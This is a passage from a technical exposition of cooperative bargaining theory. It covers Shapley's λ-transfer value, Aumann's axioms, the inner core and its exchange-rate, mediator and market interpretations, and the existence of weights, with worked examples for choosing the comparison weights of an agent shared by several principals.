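Let player 1's weight be λ and player 2's weight 1. In the contest over the weighted difference, each player's best threat is their third action, for every λ. These threats would give payoffs of (−2, −2), and so a weighted advantage to player 1 of −2λ + 2. For any λ between ½ and 2, the largest weighted sum is 2λ + 2, from the outcome (2, 2). Giving player 1 half the sum of these two quantities and player 2 half their difference, then dividing by the weights, yields payoffs of (2/λ, 2λ). At λ = 2 these would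 be (1, 4), which is infeasible because player 2 can get at most 2.5 when player 1 gets 1. The payoffs are feasible only at λ = 1, so the solution is (2, 2).

The outcome (2, 2) is a corner of the feasible set. It is efficient under every λ from ½ to 2, but equity holds only at λ = 1, so Shapley's condition is stricter here than requiring only that *some* weights support the outcome.

### Games A and B

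In Game A, the three plans give payoffs of (6, 6, 0), (3, 0, 9) and (0, 3, 9), and the two players who benefit from a plan can carry it out without the third. At equal weights each plan is worth 12, so every pair and the full group are worth 12, and a single player is worth 0. This is the three-player TU game with an empty core from the first section, and its Shapley value is (4, 4, 4).

The full group can reach (4, 4, 4) by lottery. If it picks the plans, in the order above, with probabilities p, q and r, player 3 expects 9(q + r). This must equal 4, so q + r = 4/9 and p = 5/9. Player 1 expects 6·(5/9) + 3q, which equals 4 when q = 2/9. That leaves r = 2/9, which gives player 2 an expected 4 as well. So (4, 4, 4) is a λ-transfer value of Game A with weights (1, 1, 1).

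Other guesses miss in the way the price comparison would suggest:

| Weights | v_λ for the pairs 12, 13 and 23 | v_λ(N) | Payoffs owed | Outcome with the largest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, ½) | 12, 7.5, 7.5 | 12 | (4.75, 4.75, 5) | (6, 6, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | (4, 4, 4) | Any lottery over the three plans |
| (1, 1, 2) | 12, 21, 21 | 21 | (5.5, 5.5, 5) | Any lottery over the second and third plans |

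Player 3 is owed 5 at either weight, but gets nothing with a weight of ½ and 9 with a weight of 2. Neither set of payoffs is feasible, because no lottery yields more than 12 units in total.

Giving an agent the equal weights doesn't ensure that it will choose the lottery, even though the lottery is efficient and equitable at those weights. All three plans have the same weighted sum (middle row, last column), so an agent that maximises that sum is indifferent between them. It could carry out the first plan for certain, and player 3 would get nothing.

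Players 1 and 2 get 4 each, although they could get 6 each by leaving together. This doesn't show in the λ-weighted game, where players 1 and 3 can divide their combined payoff of 12 (3 for player 1 and 9 for player 3) as they like. Player 3 could then offer 7 to player 1 and keep 5, but in the real game player 3 can offer only 3. Alvin Roth's objection to the rule is based on this difference.

In Game B, the banker game, players 1 and 2 can reach non-negative payoffs with x_1 + 4x_2 ≤ 100, and all three can reach non-negative payoffs that add up to at most 100. At equal weights, players 1 and 2 are worth 100 together, because they can reach (100, 0). The full group is also worth 100, and every other coalition is worth 0. Player 3, the banker, adds nothing to any coalition, so the Shapley value is (50, 50, 0), which the full group can reach. (Player 3's weight could be any positive number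 up to 1 without changing the result. The ratio between the other two weights has to be 1 to 1.)

Without the banker, the best equal payoffs for players 1 and 2 are 20 each. The banker raises both to 50 but gets no share of the gain. The reason is again the imagined transfer. If player 1 could take 100 and transfer half to player 2 one for one, the pair would not need a banker. The λ-transfer value thus gives player 3 more than one might expect in Game A and less in Game B. Hart describes this as a general tendency of Shapley's rule to give more weight than Harsanyi's to the full group and less to smaller coalitions.

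### Aumann's axioms

Since the procedure can look arbitrary, one would like to know which general principles lead to it. Robert Aumann answered this in a technical report in 1983, and *Econometrica* published the paper in 1985. A rule, in his sense, assigns to each game a set of selected outcomes, which may contain more than one. He imposes seven axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | The rule selects at least one outcome in every game it covers. |
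| Efficiency | Every selected outcome is efficient for the full group. |
| Conditional additivity | If the rule selects y in game V and z in game W, and y + z is efficient in the combined game V + W, then it selects y + z there. |
| Unanimity | If a coalition T has one unit to share, and a group without all of T has nothing, the only selected outcome splits the unit equally within T. |
| Closure invariance | Adding missing boundary points to the sets V(S) changes nothing. |
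| Scale covariance | Multiplying a player's utility by a positive number multiplies that player's selected payoffs by the same number. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | If the full group loses some options other than the selected outcome, and smaller coalitions keep all of theirs, the outcome stays selected. |

Aumann built this list from two older ones, taking scale covariance and IIA from Nash's bargaining theory and additivity and unanimity from the Shapley value for TU games. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists what one would normally require of any value for NTU games: it should equal the Shapley value in TU games, equal the Nash solution for two players, and not depend on the units of utility. The λ-transfer value meets all three requirements, but so do other rules, including Harsanyi's, so the axioms must require more than this to single one out.

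Additivity has to be conditional because two efficient outcomes can have an inefficient sum. Suppose the two players from the earlier example play their game twice. The outcomes (1, 11) and (3, 3) are both efficient, and they add up to (4, 14). Two rounds of (2, 8) would give (4, 16), which is better for player 2 and the same for player 1, so an efficient rule cannot select (4, 14) in the combined game.

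Aumann shows that another pair of axioms can replace additivity, which can seem an odd requirement. Under the first, adding a constant to a player's utility in every coalition adds the same constant to that player's selected payoff. The second, which is easier to accept than additivity, concerns a coin toss that decides whether the players will face V or W. If y is a reasonable compromise in both games, it should also be a reasonable compromise before the toss, unless the players can use the uncertainty to do better.

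Aumann's main theorem is that exactly one rule satisfies all seven axioms, the rule that selects the λ-transfer values. The theorem covers games that have at least one such value and meet a few regularity conditions. The important one is that the full group's frontier is smooth.

The proof also shows why the λ-weighted game appears, even though it is in none of the axioms. The proof begins with TU games, each of which is a combination of the simple games in the unanimity axiom. For example, take the three-player game in which every pair and the full group are worth 12. It is the sum of three games that each give one pair 12 units to share, minus a game that gives the full group 24, so the full group's total is 36 − 24 = 12. Each player belongs to two pairs, gets 6 from each and loses a third of the 24, or 8, which leaves 4. In this way, the axioms force the Shapley value in every TU game.

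Next, let y be any efficient outcome that the rule selects in an NTU game. By scale covariance, we can rescale the utilities so that the supporting weights at y are all 1. We then add a game in which coalitions have nothing to share but their members can transfer utility one for one. The sum of the two games is the λ-weighted game, and y is still efficient in it because y already had the largest possible weighted sum. Everyone gets 0 in the added game, so conditional additivity requires the rule to select y + 0 = y in the λ-weighted game. But that is a TU game, where the rule can select only the Shapley value, so y must equal that game's Shapley value.

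The two-player example shows how this excludes other outcomes. At (2, 8) the weights are 4 and 1, so the rescaled outcome is (8, 8). Adding free transfers turns the curved frontier into a straight line on which payoffs total 16, and the Shapley value on that line matches the rescaled outcome. At (3, 3) the weights are 6 and 1, so the rescaled outcome is (18, 3) and the total is 21. The Shapley value would be (10.5, 10.5) instead of (18, 3), so no rule that satisfies the axioms can select (3, 3).

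This part of the proof shows, without using IIA, that a rule can select *only* λ-transfer values. IIA then ensures that it selects *all* of them. If y is a λ-transfer value, we can enlarge the full group's options until they fill everything below the supporting line, or plane, at y. The axioms then imply that the rule selects y, and by IIA it still selects y when the extra options are removed.

Aumann's second theorem follows directly. Without IIA, many rules satisfy the remaining six axioms, but each selects only from the λ-transfer values, and Shapley's rule is the most inclusive. Dropping IIA makes no difference in games with only one λ-transfer value, including every two-player game to which the theorem applies.

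That robustness is useful because IIA is the most disputed axiom. If a value is an average of what might happen, removing possible outcomes ought to change it. Expecting a payoff of 50 may be sensible for a player who could get more, but it is strange once 50 is the player's maximum. Aumann concedes this but prefers to view the value as a compromise that a group or an arbitrator might choose. He describes a committee that had chosen one of three speakers to invite. He then remembered that one of the other two would have been unavailable anyway, and proposed reopening the discussion. His colleagues, including one who had criticised IIA after a recent talk, laughed off the suggestion.

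The story supports IIA less than Aumann suggests. The committee had already decided, whereas bargainers may use an attractive alternative to get a better deal before anyone decides. The axiom limits this problem because it doesn't change the smaller coalitions' options, which a group would fall back on if talks failed.

### Why the frontier has to be smooth

A frontier is smooth if each of its points has only one set of supporting weights, up to a common factor. A corner has many, and the additivity argument can fail there. Aumann gives an example with two players whose fallbacks are 0. In game W they can reach any payoffs with x_1 + x_2 ≤ 6 and x_1 + 2x_2 ≤ 8, so the frontier has a corner at (4, 2). At weights (1, 2) the largest weighted sum is 8, and each player is owed 4 weighted units. The corner gives each player exactly that amount, so (4, 2) is the λ-transfer value.

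Now add a game V in which the players have nothing to share but can make transfers one for one. Its only value is (0, 0). In the combined game the players can divide 6 units freely, so the value is (3, 3). But (0, 0) + (4, 2) = (4, 2) is efficient in the combined game, so conditional additivity requires that it be selected there.

Any weights from (1, 1) to (1, 2) support the corner at (4, 2). Weights of (1, 1) make it efficient in the combined game, and weights of (1, 2) make it equitable in W. On a smooth frontier, the same weights would have to meet both conditions.

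The condition applies only to the full group, but it still rules out some games. If an agent has a finite list of plans and can choose among them by lottery, the feasible set has flat faces and corners. Games A and B are of this kind, so Aumann's theorem doesn't strictly cover them. Rounding off the corners, even very slightly, gives a nearby smooth game to which the theorem applies.

The uniqueness result also depends on what a rule selects. Aumann's rule selects payoffs for the full group, but Hart shows that nearly the same axioms lead to the Harsanyi value if the rule must select payoffs for every coalition at once. The axioms therefore support Shapley's rule well against arbitrary alternatives but only weakly against the Harsanyi value, its closest rival.

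### Are the weights part of the solution?

Critics had often asked what the comparison weights mean. A defender of the rule can avoid the question by appealing to Aumann's axioms, which refer only to payoffs, as the abstract of his published paper emphasises. The λ's enter as a method of calculation, like the product in Nash's theory, which few people would find compelling without knowing the axioms behind it. Shapley, by contrast, saw the solution as both the payoffs and the weights, and considered the weights at least as important. He had set out to show how a game could generate comparisons of utility.

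When the outcome is at a corner of the frontier, it doesn't determine a single set of weights, so an agent that needs weights for its objective has to choose among them. On a smooth frontier, the slope at the outcome gives the weights, so someone who accepts Aumann's axioms for (2, 8) can read off 4 to 1. In Aumann's game W, the outcome (4, 2) is compatible with any weights from (1, 1) to (1, 2), and only Shapley's equity condition selects (1, 2). Suppose the agent's weights are fixed and a new plan with payoffs (3, 2.75) later becomes available. At (1, 1), the new plan scores 5.75 against 6 for the old outcome, so the agent keeps the old one. At (1, 2), the new plan scores 8.5 against 8, so the agent switches.

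## Finding weights that no coalition can beat

At the λ-transfer value of Game A, players 1 and 2 get 4 each, although they could leave together and take 6 each. The inner core excludes such outcomes. It keeps the comparison weights and the λ-weighted game v_λ but replaces the Shapley value with the core.

An outcome x that the full group can reach is in the *inner core* if there are strictly positive weights λ such that, for every coalition S,

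Σ λ_i·x_i ≥ v_λ(S), summing over the members of S.

Under this condition, the members of S have at least as much weighted utility as they could produce by themselves. The same weights must satisfy the condition for every coalition. For the full group, the condition means that x has the largest weighted sum of utilities of all feasible outcomes, so λ is a set of supporting weights for x, and x is efficient.

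Every outcome in the inner core is also in the core. If the members of S could leave and all do better, their weighted total would rise above Σ λ_i·x_i, which the condition rules out. The inner core also rejects some outcomes that no coalition could improve on for all its members, because v_λ(S) includes gains from transfers that S may be unable to make. These imaginary transfers do less harm here than in Shapley's rule, because they can only raise v_λ(S) and so make the condition stricter.

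Qin (1993), in *A Conjecture of Shapley and Shubik on Competitive Outcomes in the Cores*, points out why the weights must be positive. If player i's weight were zero, i's payoff would add nothing to the weighted total, so i alone could claim an unlimited amount and beat any outcome.

The name "inner core" goes back to Shapley and Shubik (1975), in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*. They studied trading economies with money and showed that every core outcome is what competitive prices would produce in some market that fits the game. In their closing remarks, they announced that without money such outcomes make up only "a certain 'inner core'", and left the details to a later paper. Qin proved this conjecture in 1993, with Shapley's guidance, and published three more papers on the inner core in 1993 and 1994. Myerson (1990), in *Fictitious-Transfers in Cooperative Game Theory*,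 also calls the inner core the λ-transfer core.

### Testing an outcome

It is easy to test a given outcome x if every V(S) has flat faces and finitely many corners, as it does when a coalition picks from a finite list of plans by lottery. The largest weighted sum over V(S) then occurs at a corner, so we only need to check that

Σ λ_i·(x_i − u_i) ≥ 0

for each coalition S and each corner u of V(S). Since x is fixed, these are linear inequalities in λ. To keep the weights positive, we can require them to add up to 1 and then make the smallest weight as large as possible. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of inequalities. If the smallest weight comes out positive, x is in the inner core and the solution is a set of weights that proves it. Otherwise x is outside.

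Curved sets give infinitely many inequalities, but if the full group's frontier is smooth at x, only one λ can work, up to a common factor. de Clippel (2005), *An Axiomatization of the Inner Core Using Appropriate Reduced Games*, gives an example in which three players can together reach any non-negative payoffs with x_1² + x_2² + x_3² ≤ 300. At (10, 10, 10) the only supporting weights are equal. Players 1 and 2 alone can reach x_1² + 10x_2² ≤ 910, and no other pair or single player can get much. The pair cannot reach (10, 10), because 100 + 1,000 > 910, so (10, 10, 10) is in the core. But the pair can reach (30, 1). With equal weights, that gives them a total of 31, compared with 20 at (10, 10, 10), so (10, 10, 10) is outside the inner core.

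Finding an outcome to test is harder. When x and λ are both unknown, the products λ_i·x_i make the conditions nonlinear. One can fix either and solve for the other, but alternating between the two may get stuck. The inner core also need not be convex, as Game B will show, which makes the search harder.

### Two players

With two players, the inner core hardly restricts the weights, because the only coalitions are the full group and the two single players. Any efficient outcome with positive supporting weights meets the full group's condition, and it meets the single players' conditions if each player gets at least their fallback.

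In the earlier example, both fallbacks are 0 and the frontier is x_2 = 12 − x_1². The supporting weights at a point on this curve are 2x_1 to 1, so (1, 11) is in the inner core with weights of 2 to 1, (2, 8) with 4 to 1 and (3, 3) with 6 to 1. The only efficient outcome outside the inner core is (0, 12), where the curve is level and player 1's weight would have to be zero. Every positive ratio of weights supports some outcome in the inner core, even a ratio that gives one player nearly all the weight, whereas the λ-transfer value selects only 4 to 1.

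Better fallbacks narrow the range. If player 1 could get 1 alone and player 2 could get 3 alone, the inner core would run from (1, 11) to (3, 3), and the weights would run from 2:1 to 6:1. That is still a wide range for an agent that needs one pair of weights. The inner core can be more selective only with at least three players, when some coalitions are larger than one player but smaller than the full group.

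Unlike the core, the inner core also depends on how strongly people want things. Qin (1994), in *The Inner-Core of an N-Person Game*, shows that it shrinks under convex transformations of utility, which stretch differences between high payoffs more than differences between low ones. Suppose two players share one unit, with fallbacks of 0 and no lotteries. Every split is in both the core and the inner core. If each player's utility is squared, the players still rank the splits the same way, so the core still contains all of them. But the equal split now gives utilities of (0.25, 0.25), with a weighted sum of 0.25(λ_1 + λ_2), which is at most half of the larger weight. Giving everything to the player with the larger weight yields a sum equal to that weight, so the equal split is not in the inner core. Every other split in which both players get something is excluded for the same reason, so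 only the two extreme splits remain.

### Game A

In Game A, where the three plans pay (6, 6, 0), (3, 0, 9) and (0, 3, 9), the only efficient outcome in the core is (6, 6, 0), so the inner core contains either that outcome or nothing. The test gives:

| Coalition | Weighted total at (6, 6, 0) | Best weighted total alone | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6λ_1 + 6λ_2 | 6λ_1 + 6λ_2 | None |
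| 1 and 3 | 6λ_1 | 3λ_1 + 9λ_3 | λ_3 ≤ λ_1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 6λ_2 | 3λ_2 + 9λ_3 | λ_3 ≤ λ_2/3 |

The full group's condition follows from these, and a player acting alone can get only 0. So (6, 6, 0) is in the inner core, and the weights that support it are all the positive weights in which player 3's weight is at most a third of each other player's. The linear programme returns (3, 3, 1), but (10, 10, 1) and (50, 4, 1) are equally valid. Wasteful variants such as (6, 5, 0) need no separate condition to exclude them, because they don't have the largest weighted sum at any positive weights.

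Player 3's weight has to be low enough that player 3 could not tempt player 1 or player 2 away from the first plan, even with imaginary transfers. If player 1 leaves that plan to join player 3, player 1 loses 3 units and player 3 gains 9. With weights (3, 3, 1), player 1's loss and player 3's gain each count as 9, so compensating player 1 would use up the whole gain.

An agent that maximises the weighted sum at any of these weights picks only the first plan, whereas with equal weights all three plans tie. The inner core sets no lower limit on player 3's weight, and a thousandth would do as well as a third. A weight from this range therefore reflects player 3's poor bargaining position, not how much player 3's interests matter. An agent that applied it to a new decision would carry that weak position over to a question where player 3 might have had a strong one.

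### Game B

In the banker game, players 1 and 2 can get only payoffs with x_1 + 4x_2 ≤ 100 without player 3, while all three together can divide 100 units however they like. The core contains every division of the 100 with x_1 + 4x_2 ≥ 100, since otherwise players 1 and 2 could both do better without player 3. The division (40, 40, 20), which is also the Harsanyi value of this game, is in the core because 40 + 4 × 40 = 200.

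The inner core is much smaller. At weights λ, the full group's largest weighted sum is 100 times the largest weight, because the group can give all 100 units to a player with that weight. A division of the 100 units reaches this sum only if every player who gets something has the largest weight.

Suppose player 1 gets something, and scale the weights so that the largest is 1. Then λ_1 = 1. Players 1 and 2 can reach (100, 0), which has a weighted sum of 100, so their weighted payoffs must add up to at least 100. Since λ_2 is at most 1, they need all 100 actual units, and player 3 gets nothing.

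If player 1 gets nothing, λ_1 can be smaller, which lowers the weighted total of (100, 0). Players 2 and 3 can then share the 100 units in any way that gives player 2 at least 25, the most player 2 could get with help from only player 1.

| Outcome | In the core? | In the inner core? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | Yes | Yes | (1, 1, λ_3), with λ_3 at most 1 |
| (40, 40, 20) | Yes | No | None |
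| (0, 50, 50) | Yes | Yes | (λ_1, 1, 1), with λ_1 at most ½ |
| (25, 50, 25) | Yes | No | None |

The outcomes (50, 50, 0) and (0, 50, 50) are both in the inner core, but their average, (25, 50, 25), is not, because different weights support the two outcomes. So if an agent tosses a coin between two inner-core outcomes, the expected result may fall outside the inner core.

It is odd that the banker can get up to 75 units when player 1 gets nothing, but loses everything as soon as player 1 gets a single unit. Whether to accept this result depends on why a coalition should be able to object with transfers it cannot make, for which there are three explanations.

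### Exchange rates

*Competitive Outcomes and the Inner Core of NTU Market Games* (Brangewitz and Gamp, 2011) quotes an analogy from Qin in which each player is a country with its own currency. Utilities are amounts of that currency, and the ratio λ_i/λ_j is the exchange rate between i's currency and j's. An outcome is in the inner core if there are exchange rates at which no group of countries would gain by leaving, producing on its own and trading currencies among its members.

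No such rates exist for (40, 40, 20), because every set of rates leaves either players 1 and 2 or the full group with a profitable deal. If all the currencies trade one for one, players 1 and 2 can leave, produce (100, 0) and exchange half of it, which gives them 50 each. Lowering the weight on player 1's currency to 0.6 stops this. At weights (0.6, 1, 1) the pair's best product is worth 60, and its members already have 24 + 40 = 64. But at those weights (40, 40, 20) is worth only 84, and the full group could produce (0, 100, 0), worth 100, and trade.

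This makes sense if the players can make side payments at roughly constant rates. In *Transfer rate rules and core selections in NTU games*, Iehlé (2004) explains that some core outcomes become inefficient once players agree to transfer utility, which is the problem the inner core addresses. But Iehlé also calls the inner core's requirements "very strong" and proposes a *weak inner core*. Smaller coalitions then count only what they can actually achieve, as in the ordinary core, and only the full group has to pass the weighted test, at rates the players have agreed on. With an agreed rate of one for one, (40, 40, 20) would pass. If the principals cannot pay each other, the standard inner core needs some other justification.

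### A mediator who draws lots

Lotteries can partly replace transfers. Another of Qin's papers, *The inner core and the strictly inhibitive set* (1993), considers a mediator who tries to break up an agreement x. The mediator picks a coalition S at random, with probability p(S), and invites its members to leave and take payoffs that S can reach by itself. The players know the probabilities and the payoffs on offer, but an invited player doesn't know who else was invited. The plan defeats x if each player i's average payoff when invited is at least x_i, and is higher for at least one player. The *strictly inhibitive set* contains the feasible outcomes that no such plan defeats. Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook gives a similar account of random blocking.

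The following plan defeats (40, 40, 20) in Game B:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present agreement | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Probability 0.9: all three form | 34.5 | 45 | 20.5 |
| Probability 0.1: players 1 and 2 form | 100 | 0 | No invitation |
| Average when invited | 41.05 | 40.5 | 20.5 |

Both coalitions can achieve the payoffs the plan offers, since 34.5 + 45 + 20.5 = 100 and 100 + 4·0 = 100. Without the banker, players 1 and 2 can produce 100 units only if player 1 takes all of them. In return, player 1 accepts 5.5 less than now in the other cases, when all three players form a coalition and can transfer units one for one, and most of that goes to player 2. The plan thus in effect transfers units from player 1 to player 2, and the gain comes from the 20 units that player 3 does not receive when the pair forms alone.

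The same mechanism explains why the banker is safe at (0, 50, 50). Player 1 has nothing to give up when all three players form a coalition, and payoffs cannot be negative, so player 1 cannot compensate player 2.

No plan of this kind can defeat an outcome x in the inner core. If weights λ support x there, then whichever coalition S the mediator picks, its members' weighted total under the plan is at most v_λ(S), and they already have at least that much. Averaged over all the draws, the plan therefore cannot raise anyone's payoff without lowering someone else's. The paper also proves the converse for games whose sets V(S) have flat faces and corners, so in those games the strictly inhibitive set and the inner core are the same. The converse holds because, by linear programming, if no positive weights satisfy the inequalities, some non-negative multipliers for the inequalities prove it. When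 scaled to add up to 1, these multipliers are the mediator's probabilities, so a failed test also produces a plan for breaking the agreement. de Clippel and Minelli (2002), in *Two remarks on the inner core*, obtain a similar result for exchange economies with smooth, concave utilities.

The mediator has to keep the draw secret. If player 2 knew that only players 1 and 2 had invitations, player 2 would expect 0 and refuse. But players 1 and 2 don't need a mediator if they can bind themselves to a lottery. With probability 0.9, they would hire player 3 for 20 units, which leaves 35 for player 1 and 45 for player 2. Otherwise, they would go ahead alone with (100, 0). Player 1's expected payoff is 41.5 and player 2's is 40.5.

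de Clippel (2003), in *Invariance with respect to Re-Evaluations of Coalitional Power*, builds an axiom on this idea. Suppose the players are about to agree on x. Any coalition could then consider hiring outsiders by paying them what x gives them, and could use a lottery to decide whom to hire. The axiom requires x to remain a reasonable agreement when coalitions have this power. For games with convex sets and smooth frontiers, the inner core is the largest rule that satisfies the axiom and gives every player at least their fallback. de Clippel finds the lotteries natural, since the usual reason for assuming convex sets is that players can use lotteries anyway.

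The Shapley value violates this axiom even in TU games. Suppose player 1 can earn 6 by working with player 2, player 3 or both, and no other coalition earns anything. The Shapley value is (4, 1, 1). Now suppose the players can hire each other at these payoffs. Player 1 can hire player 2 for 1, so player 1 alone is worth 5. Players 2 and 3 can each hire player 1 for 4, so each alone is worth 2. The Shapley value of this revised game is (13/3, 5/6, 5/6), which gives player 1 more than the original agreement did.

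The weak point is the assumption that outsiders accept whenever a coalition offers them what they have now. In Game B, player 3 would get 20 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, or 18 on average, which is less than the present 20. Player 3 could foresee this and refuse to work with players 1 and 2 unless they dropped the lottery. Players 1 and 2 would then have only what they can reach alone, such as (20, 20), so they would probably drop it. The inner core's result for the banker therefore depends on the banker being unable to make such a threat.

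An example from de Clippel's 2005 paper shows how much can depend on ignoring the risk of exclusion. Three players can get up to 3 each if they all cooperate. In each pair there is a favoured member, who can get up to 9 if the other gets 0, while the other can get at most 1. Player 1 is favoured in the pair with player 2, player 2 in the pair with player 3, and player 3 in the pair with player 1. No pair can reach (3, 3), so (3, 3, 3) is in the core. It is outside the inner core, because the three pairs' conditions are

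3λ_1 + 3λ_2 ≥ 9λ_1, 3λ_2 + 3λ_3 ≥ 9λ_2 and 3λ_1 + 3λ_3 ≥ 9λ_3,

and adding them gives 6(λ_1 + λ_2 + λ_3) ≥ 9(λ_1 + λ_2 + λ_3), which is impossible for positive weights. Since (3, 3, 3) is the only efficient outcome, the inner core of this game is empty.

The plan that defeats (3, 3, 3) picks each pair with probability ⅓ and gives the favoured member 9. An invited player is equally likely to get 9 or 0, so the average is 4.5. But each player is left out a third of the time. If that means getting 0, the average across the three possible draws is 3, which everyone already has, so nobody would gain by signing up before the draw. No single pair can defeat (3, 3, 3) by drawing lots over whether to hire the third player, either. De Clippel's theorem doesn't apply to this example because the full group's set has a corner at (3, 3, 3).

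Ignoring the risk of exclusion is reasonable if a player who isn't invited can wait for the next invitation, and Qin's paper also describes the strictly inhibitive set using a process that matches players over time. It is less reasonable when principals make one decision about one shared agent. In that case, the lottery that players 1 and 2 can hold by themselves is a more serious objection to an agreement than the rotation among three pairs.

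Myerson (2007), in *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information*, extends random blocking to players with private information. The mediator must give them a reason to report it honestly, and an agreement may need to offer severance payments to keep players from joining a blocking plan.

### Prices in a market

Shapley and Shubik's conjecture gives the weights a third meaning, as prices. Qin's proof turns the game into Billera and Bixby's *induced market*. Each player starts with one unit of a personal input, which can be thought of as their time. There is one type of good for each player, and player i gets utility only from good i. Anyone who hires the members of S can produce any payoffs in V(S) in the form of these goods. In a competitive equilibrium, producers maximise their profits at the given prices, players buy the best they can afford, and supply equals demand.

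Let x be an outcome in the inner core with weights λ. If good i is priced at λ_i and player i's time at λ_i·x_i, player i can sell their time and buy exactly x_i units of good i. A producer who hires the members of S pays them Σ λ_i·x_i and can sell the product for at most v_λ(S). The inner core's condition therefore means that no producer can profit from hiring any coalition. Qin proves that these are the only equilibria, so the competitive equilibrium payoffs of the induced market are exactly the inner core.

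In Game B, the prices that go with (40, 40, 20) would be 40, 40 and 20 for the players' time and 1 for each good. A producer could then hire players 1 and 2 for 80, make 100 units of good 1 and sell them for 100. At (50, 50, 0), hiring the pair costs 100, so this profit disappears. The banker's time has a price of zero because anyone in this market can sell one good and buy another, so the banker's service of letting players 1 and 2 share their surplus freely is no longer scarce.

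Qin's theorem covers only games that some market represents, which requires V to be *totally balanced*. Brangewitz and Gamp explain this condition in terms of time. If the players divide their time among several coalitions, the full group must be able to match whatever they get in total, and the same must hold within every smaller coalition. Game B meets this condition, but Game A does not. If each pair in Game A forms half of the time, the players get (4.5, 4.5, 9) in total, which the full group cannot reach. So the weights for Game A cannot be interpreted as market prices, although its inner core still exists.

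In large economies, where each person is a negligible part of the whole, the extra requirement rules out no core outcomes. Qin (1994) proves in *An Inner Core Equivalence Theorem* that the core, the inner core and the competitive outcomes then coincide. With only a few players they can differ greatly, as in Game B.

Qin's second theorem shows that V doesn't determine which outcome in the inner core competition would select, or which set of weights. For any outcome in the inner core of a market game, there is a market that fits the game and has that outcome as its only competitive result. Brangewitz and Gamp extend this from single outcomes to a large class of closed subsets of the inner core. Shapley and Shubik had already explained the corresponding result for economies with money by the information lost when a market is reduced to a game. The game records the best that each coalition can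 do, but leaves out who owns which goods and most of what people prefer. Two groups of principals with identical sets V(S) could therefore face different competitive prices, and an agent couldn't work out from V(S) which prices to use as weights.

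## When a rule gives no weights, or more than one set

Each rule defines weights by a condition they must meet. In some games no weights meet it, and in others several sets do. If some weights can be zero, a λ-transfer value exists in almost any game that principals are likely to face, but a weight of zero causes other problems.

### Why λ-transfer weights usually exist

The existence proof uses the correction from the search procedure, which raises the weight of a player who gets less than their Shapley payoff and lowers the weight of a player who gets more. Kohlberg and Neyman give a full proof for games with threats, and the argument is slightly simpler when the sets V(S) are fixed. Shift the utilities so that every fallback is 0, scale the weights to add up to 1, and let K be the largest payoff any player can get. For weights λ, take an outcome y with the largest weighted sum and change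 each weight to

λ_i + [φ_i(v_λ) − λ_i·y_i] / K.

The new weights still add up to 1, because the Shapley payoffs and the weighted payoffs λ_i·y_i both add up to v_λ(N). They also cannot be negative if coalitions that merge can still do what they could do apart. In that case the Shapley value gives each player at least their fallback, so φ_i is at least 0, and since λ_i·y_i is at most K·λ_i, the correction subtracts at most λ_i. If the correction leaves every weight unchanged, then φ_i(v_λ) = λ_i·y_i for every player, so y is a λ-transfer value.

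In the earlier two-player example, with the frontier x_2 = 12 − x_1², K is 12. At weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the best outcome is (1, 11), which gives the players 0.67 and 3.67 in weighted units. Each should get 2.17, so player 1 is 1.5 short, and the correction moves 1.5/12 = 0.125 of weight from player 2 to player 1. The new weights are 0.79 and 0.21, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the 4 to 1 ratio found earlier, both players get the 1.6 they should, so the weights don't change.

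Ties between plans can make the corrected weights jump as λ changes, so we can't use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which requires continuity, to show that the correction leaves some weights unchanged. In Game A, where the plans give (6, 6, 0), (3, 0, 9) and (0, 3, 9), player 3 gets nothing if their weight is slightly below the others' and 9 if it is slightly above. At equal weights, every lottery over the plans is a best outcome, so the correction has a whole set of possible results. Kakutani's theorem allows for this if the set of results is non-empty and convex for every λ, and if, whenever a sequence of λs and their corrections converges, the limit of the corrections is a possible correction for the limit of the λs. Some λ then belongs to its own set of results. In Game A, equal weights do, because one of the tied lotteries gives (4, 4, 4).

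The proof therefore assumes that the full group's feasible set is convex, includes its boundary and is bounded above, and that every v_λ(S) is finite and varies continuously with λ. Convexity is essential because, without lotteries, Game A has no λ-transfer value. Its best outcomes at equal weights are then just the three plans, none of which gives (4, 4, 4), and no other weights work.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the proof to stochastic games, in which the players' choices also affect the situation they face next. A solution exists whether or not the players discount the future, but Kakutani's theorem doesn't give a way to find the weights.

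### Weights of zero

The proof allows a weight of zero. If λ_i = 0, the condition λ_i·x_i = φ_i(v_λ) requires player i's Shapley payoff to be zero but doesn't restrict x_i.

For example, suppose player 1 can help player 2 but can't gain from any plan. Both fallbacks are 0, and with player 1's help player 2 can get 6. At any positive weights, the pair's total is 6λ_2 and the Shapley value gives each player half of it, but player 1 can't get more than 0. With K = 6, each correction moves half of player 2's weight to player 1. Only the weights (1, 0) stay unchanged. At those weights both Shapley payoffs are 0, so every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 0 is a solution, including one where player 2 gets no help.

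This result is perverse. The rule calls for rewarding player 1's contribution, but no such reward is possible, so it puts all the weight on player 1, the one principal who gains nothing from the agent's choice. An agent using weights of (1, 0) would have no reason to help player 2, even though helping would leave nobody worse off. The inner core avoids this problem here because it contains (0, 6) with any positive weights.

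Shapley's original definition allows some weights to be zero. Aumann requires positive weights, partly because he finds the intuitive meaning of a zero weight "murky". He also assumes *non-levelness*, meaning that the full group's frontier has no level stretches. This condition makes all supporting weights positive. The example violates it, because player 2 can go from 2 to 6 along the frontier without player 1 losing anything. Aumann adds that zero weights had played no significant role in applications of the rule.

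Kern's *The Shapley transfer value without zero weights* (1985) also gives conditions under which a λ-transfer value with positive weights exists. A simple sufficient condition follows from the proof. If the correction leaves a player's weight at zero, that player must add nothing to any coalition's weighted total. So no weight can end at zero if, in every pair, each player can raise the other's payoff above the other's fallback by joining them. This is because at least one player, j, has a positive weight, and any other player i would add to the weighted total by joining j.

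Game A meets this condition, as does the two-player example with the curved frontier, even though that frontier is level at (0, 12). The game in which only player 1 can help doesn't meet it. Principals of a shared agent can check the condition by asking whether each has something to offer each of the others.

### A game with no λ-transfer value

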